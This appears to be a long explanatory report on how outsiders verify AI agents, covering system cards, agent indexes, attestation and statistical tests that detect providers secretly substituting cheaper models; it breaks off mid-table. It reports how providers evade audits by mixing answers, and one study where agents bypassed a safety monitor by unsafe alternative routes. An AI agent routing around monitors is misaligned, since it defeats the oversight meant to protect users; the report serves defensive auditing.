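# Independent verification of AI agents: the evidence, who gathers it, and how it informs trust

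## What there is to verify about an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to take actions it chooses, such as changing a booking or sending a payment, instead of only replying in text. Independent verification means that someone other than the agent's maker gathers evidence about the agent and checks the maker's statements against that evidence. This has become a practical concern because companies now buy agents they did not build and cannot inspect, then connect them to customers and bank accounts.

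*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop in which current agents work. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its available tools, observes the result, and plans again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves a step. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory.

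Suppose a vendor offers a group of clinics an agent that answers patients, books appointments and issues refunds of up to $200. The vendor wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the clinics' calendar and payment system, but another company owns the model and runs it on its own servers. The clinics can see little beyond the agent's messages to patients. The vendor cannot inspect the model, and the model company may not know about the clinics.

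Agents often combine the work of more than one company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. According to the index, when a business builds its agent on someone else's platform, the business and the platform make the agent jointly, and "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the company that trains a model is generally not the company that serves it to users, so the serving company can lie to anyone checking the system about which model it is serving.

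### The parts of an agent, and how they change

Seven parts of the clinics' agent affect what it does. The model produces the text and selects the actions. The instructions, or system prompt, are standing text that the vendor places before every conversation. Tools connect the agent to the calendar and the payment system, and permissions, such as the $200 ceiling, limit what it may do there. Memory carries information from one step or conversation to the next. The host is the set of machines and serving software on which the model runs. The operating company can change most of the other parts and is responsible for them.

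An AI agent can get worse even when its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse, and they were right. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) stayed the same while Anthropic changed the product around them. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium, because the screen seemed to freeze during long spells of thinking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) singled out a March 26 change that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later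 turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. On April 16, by Anthropic's account, its engineers added an instruction to make the answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the code worse, and they removed it four days later.

A check of which model was running would have found nothing wrong on any of those days. Users noticed problems, and their complaints led to the investigation, but they could not tell what had changed because each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic could not tell at first either, because its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

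Faults in the host can have much the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced weaker answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One of them sent some requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late that month.

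Outsiders may not know which base model an agent's model was built from. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells software for programmers, launched Composer 2, a new version of its own coding model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that employees of the company that makes Kimi examined the product and found their own model underneath. A Cursor co-founder conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", and the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Composer 2 extends Kimi K2.5 with further training. Cursor had added a great deal of its own, so "our model" was not exactly false. But a customer with a policy on where its models come from would have wanted to know, and few customers have staff who know the base model from the inside, as the people who caught the omission did.

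The risks from changes in tools, permissions and ownership are easier to infer than to document. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting outside tools, and the operator of an outside tool can change what it returns without notice. They also report that agents from the business-software company HubSpot ask for human approval by default but can run without it when an event starts them automatically. The vendor of the clinics' agent could change a similar setting, or sell itself to a competitor, and patients would see no difference in the chat window.

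### Five kinds of claim

A claim is a checkable statement about a system. Claims about agents come in five kinds, and evidence for a claim of one kind rarely settles a claim of another.

| What the claim is about | The vendor's version, for the clinics | What it leaves open, even if true |
|---|---|---|
| Which system this is | The agent runs on model X with version 14 of our instructions | Whether model X is any good with patients |
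| What computation ran | Model X, unaltered, produced this particular reply | Whether the reply was right |
| How the system behaves | In 98% of test conversations it passed urgent symptoms to a nurse | Whether real patients write like the test ones |
| What it did | On May 3 it refunded $80 to this patient, within its authority | Which model was running at the time |
| How the developer works | We rerun all our tests before we change the instructions | Whether the tests are worth running |

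Buyers are most likely to overrate the activity record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) argues that even a digitally signed record is like a logbook written by the crew. The entries may be accurate and thorough, and later tampering may be easy to detect, but every entry comes from the software whose integrity is in question. If the vendor had quietly swapped the model, the log would still look correct. An aircraft's flight recorder is better evidence because the airline neither builds it nor controls who opens it. Sokolov adds that even perfect proof of what was running on the machine would not show that anyone had authorised the agent's actions, such as issuing a refund.

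Claims about behaviour are hard to verify for a different reason. They cover situations the tester has not seen. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, in the newsletter fathomai, quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, calling agents "the hardest things to evaluate and to test" because they can encounter so many situations. Brown says that if the developer has not built a way to run repeatable tests, an outside auditor can attack the system to find weaknesses or test small components one at a time, and must then judge whether the whole system is probably safe.

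The kinds of claim also depend on one another. A test result applies to the particular combination of model, instructions and settings that was tested. Anyone who tested Claude Code on March 3, 2026, for example, tested an agent with a default setting that changed the next day. So an evaluation is of little use to the clinics unless other evidence continues to show that the system answering their patients is the one that was tested.

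### Who checks what for whom

Network security already has names for the parties to a check. In remote attestation, one computer gives another believable information about its own state. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document that describes an architecture, not as a standard. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements expected from a system in good order, and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide what to do. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system sends patient records only to machines known to be in a good state.

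For the clinics, the attester could be the server that runs the model. Its evidence might be a digest, a short fingerprint of the model's files, signed by a chip. The reference value would be the fingerprint that the model company publishes for model X. An independent firm, as verifier, compares the two and reports a match. The clinics, as relying party, can still decide not to rely on the model. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier's rules for judging evidence from the relying party's rules for acting on the result. For example, the clinics could decide that a match from two days ago is recent enough for booking appointments but too old for refunds. Birkholz and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a quality of the other system and trust as a choice someone makes about that system.

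The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to the verifier. A vendor with hundreds of customers will prefer the passport model, because it can use one result for all of them. The clinics might prefer the background check, because the passport model lets the vendor choose the verifier and when verification happens, though the clinics can always reject a verifier they do not trust.

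None of this helps if the system under examination writes its own report. The usual remedy is a chain of measurements. Start-up code that is hard to alter measures the next program before it runs, that program measures the one after it, and so on. Nothing measures the start-up code itself, so a manufacturer vouches for it, in the role that Birkholz and colleagues call endorser. Anyone relying on the report then has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. That is often an improvement, but Sokolov is right that it shifts the question of trust without resolving it.

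The roles carry over to agents fairly well, but reference values less so. A model file has a correct fingerprint, and a refund has a correct upper limit, but nobody publishes a known-good value for "answers patients sensibly". Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told fathomai that she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what good means. Much of the verifier's job for claims about behaviour is therefore to settle what counts as a pass.

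### Words for checking

That may be partly why the rest of the vocabulary is so confusing. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained to fathomai that terms like "AI audit" are "so semantically charged" that it is almost impossible to know which activity the speaker means. Six terms are worth distinguishing.

Verification checks evidence against a stated claim, as when a technician confirms that the payment system rejects a refund of $201. Validation checks whether the system suits its purpose. For the clinics, that might mean finding out whether a $200 ceiling resolves the billing complaints that patients actually bring. An evaluation is a set of tests that measures what a system can do or how it behaves, such as running 500 simulated patient conversations and counting the wrong bookings. Chowdhury considers a benchmark alone to be only a test, because an evaluation also has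 to define its scope, choose its methods, and analyse and report the results. In an audit, an outside party examines claims and practices against stated criteria and writes a report, as when a firm reviews how the vendor handles patient data. Certification is a formal decision that a product or organisation meets a standard, for a stated scope and time. The UL safety mark on a toaster is a familiar example. In accreditation, a separate body confirms that the firm issuing certificates is competent and independent.

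The differences matter when an agent is sold, because a vendor could truthfully show the clinics a security certificate for its office network when nobody has tested the agent on a patient's message. The timing of a check also matters. A toaster behaves the same from day to day, and a financial auditor works from a fixed set of books, but fathomai warns that an agent that passed last month may behave differently today.

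### Three meanings of "verifiable AI"

The phrase "verifiable AI" can be confusing because researchers use it for provable computation, for formally verified design, and for claims or records that outsiders can check.

Provable computation shows that, in a single run, a stated model turned a particular input into a particular output. The evidence is either a signature from a chip or a cryptographic proof, which is called a zero-knowledge proof if it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. Neither shows that the output is safe, so the clinics could hold a valid proof for a reply that gave a patient dangerous advice.

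Formally verified design has older roots in the branch of computer science where people prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined verification as any method that gives "high confidence that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints", and gave seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example of software that had passed a mathematical check against its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) named the goal "Verified AI" and described what it would require. A verifying program takes a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and a property, *Φ*, and reports whether *S* satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If it doesn't, the program usually provides a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

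Each of the three inputs is hard to supply for AI. The environment of a self-driving car includes other drivers, and nobody can list everything they might do. A neural network is too large and irregular to model the way an engineer models a circuit. It is also unclear what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Seshia and colleagues advised specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, whatever its vision component does. The advice also suits the clinics' agent, because "no refund above $200" can be specified exactly and "understands what the patient wants" cannot.

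A decade later, the programme has not reached working agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. They write an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and ask whether it satisfies a safety property φ, written π ⊨ φ. Much of the difficulty is in writing φ. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

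Blocking bad actions one at a time has its own problem, which shows up in the measure that the review calls the safe success rate:

SSR = (tasks completed correctly with π ⊨ φ) / (all tasks)

A guarantee about each step an agent takes is different from a guarantee about the whole job. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate was still below 5% in most settings because the agents took other unsafe routes. This is one study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the figures may well change.

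*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group from companies, universities and research institutes, made checkable claims a subject in their own right. It argues that AI developers had adopted non-binding ethics principles and that outsiders could not tell whether the developers followed them. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. It distinguishes this from formal verification, since most of what people want to know about a developer cannot be proved. Falsifiability alone rules out many claims. Among the paper's samples, an auditor could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" would first have to be made much more specific. The paper also concedes that some important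 claims cannot be verified at all.

Brundage and colleagues borrowed a way of laying out such a case from the nuclear and aviation industries, in which a claim rests on evidence and an explicit argument connects the two. The vendor's claim might be that the agent never refunds a patient more than $200. The evidence would be the payment system's settings and six months of refund records. The argument would be that the payment system rejects any larger sum regardless of the model's output, and that the agent has no other way to move money. This layout makes it easy to see that nothing prevents two refunds of $150 to the same patient on the same afternoon, so the vendor has to narrow the claim or change the system.

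## What developers publish about their agents

The easiest evidence for the clinics to get is whatever the vendor and the model company have already published, because the clinics can read it before signing anything and without anyone's permission. It is usually a model card or system card, and occasionally an inventory of components.

### Cards and inventories

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, how its developer trained and tested it, and its limitations. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. A system card should also cover the product around the model, such as its filters and tools, though companies use the two names loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers now commonly publish their pre-release test results in model cards or system cards.

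Anyone with access to a model can rerun a test if the model's card gives the test, the settings and the score, but many cards omit some of these details. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often held only general warnings, with no test method and no account of when the model fails. No test could disprove a warning such as "may generate harmful content". Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model's documentation contained, so popularity was no guide to the documentation's quality either.

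The idea of a component inventory comes from ordinary software, where a "software bill of materials" lists a program's packages so that users can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an inventory for an AI system should contain. Its seven groups of entries cover the inventory itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for the whole system include its components and the outside services to which it sends data. The entries for each model include its version, its producer, any earlier model it derives from, and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its files. Such an inventory for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 on launch day.

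Anyone who holds the model file can check it against the published hash. The clinics don't hold the file, so the hash helps them only if someone else can show that the server loaded the file that matches it.

Most inventories would also be thin at present. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with an open-source tool, which scores each one out of 100:

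score = P × Σ (fields present / fields in the category) × (weight of the category)

Here *P* is a penalty for missing important fields. The mean score was 54.31, which overstates how complete the inventories were, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields that the file format itself requires, and every inventory had those. The category for model-card information, such as datasets and limitations, was on average 19.5% complete. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions had real content instead of placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it could extract only what it recognised on public pages. Counting filled fields is also a poor way to judge a document. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing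 when it measures only the documentation.

The Agent2Agent protocol is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. In this protocol, an agent card is a machine-readable file at a fixed web address that lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. The provider can sign the card. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature establishes who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the description of the agent is true.

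The other kind of agent card is closer to a system card for the whole agent. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes one for healthcare that covers each model's role, the tools, the memory, the workflow, the intended clinical use, the evaluations and the known limitations. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted something similar, like a nutrition label, with evidence that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. This kind of card would help the clinics most, but few developers publish anything like it.

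### The AI Agent Index

The best evidence on that point is the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents, then screened them by hand. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue goals that take several steps, change things outside the chat window and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be significant, meaning that it drew heavy search traffic, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several industry groups or safety pledges. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and general in purpose. Thirty agents qualified: 12 chat products, five that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The clinics' agent would have been too specialized to qualify, so the Index is a guide to the large,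 prominent end of the market and only a rough one to small vendors.

For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, its autonomy and the controls on it, its interactions with websites and other systems, and its safety and evaluation. They used public documents and demonstration accounts, and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second person reviewed every entry. Developers then had four weeks to correct the entries about their own products. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The team could have missed a document, but most developers did not respond when given the chance to point one out.

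The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. These included 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the fields in the other five categories. Developers evidently describe their products fairly fully but disclose much less about safety. Business platforms had no public information for 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

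Staufer and colleagues count only four agents with safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated system cards. Claude Code is the only agent in the Index with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of several models its users can choose. Much of the safety evidence for Claude Code therefore came from a document about the model, which is only one part of the agent, and the problems it had in March and April 2026 came from its other parts.

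### Whether developers are becoming more open

The longest-running measure of openness covers companies and their main models, not agents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Indicators include whether a company discloses its main sources of training data, a default system prompt and a log of changes to the model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

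The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, but the three averages don't measure quite the same thing. Only nine indicators carried over unchanged from 2024 to 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, and now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added companies that publish little, such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. In 2024, every company in the index had submitted its own report.

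Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The spread between companies is perhaps more informative than the average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so nearly full disclosure is evidently possible for a commercial developer. But the index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company would also earn points for publishing terrible safety results.

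Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is a newer survey of what happens after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it covers 13 model providers and draws on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The survey describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information through private channels. A regulator may therefore learn things about model X that the clinics do not.

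### What a published document establishes

A developer that publishes a statement about its agent is committed to particular words on a particular date. Suppose a vendor supplies an agent to clinics, and its documentation states that the agent never refunds a patient more than $200. One refund of $250 would prove the statement false, and any patient or clinic employee could notice it. Clinics that had relied on the statement could show it to a court or a regulator, and their case would be stronger if the contract incorporated the document. A salesperson's assurance on the phone would be much weaker evidence. Publishing a statement doesn't make it true, but it does make lying riskier, provided that the wording is specific and somebody can check it.

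The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers to disclose certain risks, but Chae and colleagues note that these requirements apply mainly to models above very high thresholds of training compute. They are more likely to cover the company that made a model than a vendor that connected it to a payment system.

Missing information is much harder to interpret. In the Agent Index, "None" means that the team confirmed something does not exist, while "None found" means only that they found no public information. If the field for outside testing is empty, perhaps nobody tested the agent, or perhaps somebody did and it passed, or it failed badly and the developer kept the report private. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices, which assumes that they have such evidence.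 For many of these agents, nobody outside the company knows whether that evidence exists. The clinics can narrow the possibilities by asking the vendor directly, since a refusal to answer is more informative than an empty field.

Selective disclosure by developers can still mislead readers. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability benchmarks, but many of those nine had no published safety evaluation. HubSpot reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, on its agents, but it gives neither the method nor the results. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score is due to test questions appearing in the training data.

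For the clinics, the most serious limitation of a model card is that it describes the model rather than the agent. The card for model X might accurately show that the model refuses to help with weapons and answers medical exam questions well. But the clinics need to know whether the agent books the right patient, whether it passes urgent symptoms to a nurse and whether a cleverly worded message can get a refund out of it. Those outcomes depend on the parts that the vendor added to the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who read only model documentation may be falsely reassured. A good model card is still worth having, but it is much more useful for ruling out an agent than for recommending one, because a model that fails basic tests is unlikely to improve inside an agent.

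### The case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. Attackers could use a precise description of a filter to get around it, or a penetration test report to break in before the flaws are fixed. An agent vendor that rents its model may have little to sell besides its instructions and scaffold, and publishing those would hand them to competitors. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models that companies use in-house, and consider how to reduce the risks in each case. That is better than keeping a whole document secret because one paragraph is sensitive.

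Secrecy justifies fewer of the gaps than it might seem to. The trade-secret argument is strongest for training data and computing power, which are among the subjects on which companies in the Transparency Index disclose least. On average, they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model. The clinics could do without this information, since knowing how many chips trained model X would not help them decide whether to let it issue refunds.

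The empty safety fields cover guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent from the rest of a computer), the types of risk tested, internal results, outside testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties and known incidents. The Index counted a field as empty only if there was no public information, and the entries it could fill averaged 14 words. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that a named firm tested the agent in June, or that the developer pays people who report flaws. Full test results can be sensitive, but a developer could publish the scope, the date and a summary, and show the rest to an auditor in confidence.

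Companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index also gave weaker reasons than security. According to Wan and colleagues, one company did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, and a third was too busy. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Lack of time is a fairer excuse for a small vendor like the one the clinics use than for a large company, but if the tests have been done, the vendor can complete the eight safety fields with a page of short answers. If they haven't, it can write "none", and the clinics will know that they have to arrange the testing themselves.

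## Statistical tests of which model is answering

A good card for model X is of little use to the clinics if another model is answering their patients. The provider can secretly switch to a model that is cheaper to run and keep charging the old price. Researchers call this model substitution, and a single reply is not enough to detect it. The substitute might be a smaller model, an older release or a quantised copy of the right model, with its weights stored at lower precision to save memory and computing power.

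Someone with black-box access can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the weights or the servers. They can still collect many replies and compare them with the advertised model's output, which gives statistical evidence but not proof. *DiFR* (2025) notes that replaying a computation with the same random seed makes it much harder for a provider to cheat. A chip can also sign a report of what it loaded. Both methods need the provider's cooperation.

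### Names, benchmarks and fingerprints

Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that with the right hidden instruction, every substitute model claimed to be the advertised one. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, avoided such questions because the answers are unreliable. They tested ten commercial gateways, which resell many companies' models through one account, and found that some substituted models without disclosing it.

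A second approach is to run a public benchmark and compare the score with the published one. This catches crude swaps but not careful ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general-knowledge benchmark and a quantised copy scored 77.84%. Benchmark questions are also public, so a provider can recognise them and send only those to the real model. A provider that never disclosed its temperature, a setting that governs how often a model picks less likely words, can also blame that setting for a low score.

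Fingerprinting uses questions chosen because different models answer them differently. LLMmap, for example, sends a short list of prompts and matches the answers against a database of known models, so it can also suggest which model was substituted. *KBF* (2026) takes its questions from the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they recall. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been substituted.

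### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor has to compare the general pattern of many replies from the endpoint and from a genuine copy of the model, because individual replies to the same prompt won't match exactly even if the endpoint runs the genuine model. Cai and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on 100 prompts with random word choice switched off, and the providers' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

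Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the endpoint, then measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the sets:

D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the endpoint set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

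The preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). D measures how much more similar replies are within each set than between the two sets. If one model wrote both sets, D is close to zero. To decide how large a D is suspicious, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two sets, recompute D, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the endpoint fails the test.

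With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantised and otherwise altered models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven served something different from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A hidden watermark or a badly implemented setting can also make an endpoint fail the test, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the provider was dishonest.

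### The audit of unofficial endpoints

The evidence from unofficial resellers is more damning. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to leading models without documenting where that access comes from, including in countries where the official companies don't sell. They searched research code and found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular ones, testing eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at each, 24 endpoints in all.

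Eleven of the 24 failed LLMmap's fingerprint check, and three more matched the right model only loosely. At two of the services, replies sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Model equality testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons on four benchmarks.

To test these methods, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three genuine and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions, while the equality test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% error rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain the eleven failures. But four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for,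 so the tool may have mistaken one related model for another in some of those four cases. The other seven matched weaker or older models, or the non-reasoning version of a reasoning model.

More expensive services did not seem more likely to provide the advertised model. One service charged the full official price for the GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B. Another charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o mini, and its replies looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. In a regression over all 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy fell (*p* = 0.49). These results show that a high price does not guarantee the advertised model, but 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that this "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive services are more faithful.

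These three sellers also don't represent the rest of the market well. The risk of getting a substitute is much smaller for a vendor that buys model X directly from its developer than for one that buys through an anonymous reseller.

### Mixing real and substitute answers

A provider that expects an audit has subtler options than replacing every answer, such as quantising the model. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same method was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

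A provider can also send only some requests, chosen at random, to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantised model with 80% from the original, the equality test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an endpoint that served only the original. Log probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it chose, are a stronger signal, but many providers don't supply them, and those that do could stop supplying them.

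Random mixing is effective because it dilutes averages. Suppose an auditor gives every reply a score, and the substitute's replies score *d* higher on average than the real model's. Individual scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. If the provider replaces a fraction ε of the replies, the average moves by only εd, but the random error in an average of *n* replies is still about σ/√n. The auditor needs the movement to exceed the error by some factor *c*:

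εd ≥ c × σ/√n, and so n ≥ (cσ / εd)²

A *c* of about 2.5 gives a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If *d* is half of σ, an auditor needs (2.5/0.5)² = 25 replies to catch a provider that replaces every answer. If the provider replaces only 10% of answers, the signal is ten times smaller and the auditor needs 2,500 replies. At 1%, the auditor needs 250,000.

The arithmetic is kinder if the substitute sometimes produces a reply that the real model would almost never write. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such a reply a "tell". If a fraction *q* of the substitute's replies are tells, each request exposes the provider with probability εq. To keep the chance of seeing no tell below δ, the auditor needs

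m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is six requests against full substitution and 60 against 10% substitution, which is ten times as many instead of a hundred.

IRIS, the method in that paper, asks models for random digits and strings, which they produce with characteristic biases. In experiments with commercial models, IRIS needed roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to distinguish honest endpoints from those that replaced 5, 10, 20 and 40% of answers, so halving the fraction replaced about doubled the number of queries. The models in these pairs differed clearly. The paper proves that no test can avoid the square law when the substitute closely resembles the real model. Even for clearly different pairs, a working audit that fixes its false-alarm rate in advance needs more queries. With 80 queries, such an audit caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average.

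### Counting unlikely answers: API-TAIL

Looking for rare, odd replies creates a new problem, because honest providers also use different temperatures, penalise repeated words to different degrees and add their own default instructions. They usually don't document these settings. An auditor who compares all providers with one reference setup will accuse some honest ones.

An honest provider's settings shift a whole batch of replies together, whereas partial substitution leaves most replies alone and adds a few that look wrong. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) bases a three-step test on this difference.

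First, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model over each reply and works out how surprising the reply is. For the token at position *t*, the surprisal *sₜ* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it. *Hₜ* is the surprisal to expect on average at that position, and *σₜ²* is its variance. The score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A reply that the model could easily have written scores near zero. A score of 3 means the reply is three standard deviations more surprising than usual.

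Second, the auditor recomputes the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This cancels most of the shift caused by an honest provider's settings, but a reply from another model tends to stay surprising at any temperature.

Third, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor generates honest replies on the trusted copy under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within for each configuration, and uses the highest of these counts. For 200 requests, the limits ranged from five to eight replies.

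Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.069 on any endpoint. The researchers judged honesty from the providers' own documentation and a short check of whether the endpoint applied the temperature setting, so one or two might have been cheating. Even then, the rate for the honest ones would still be at most 0.069.

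To simulate substitution, the researchers mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the advertised model. The table gives the statistical power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
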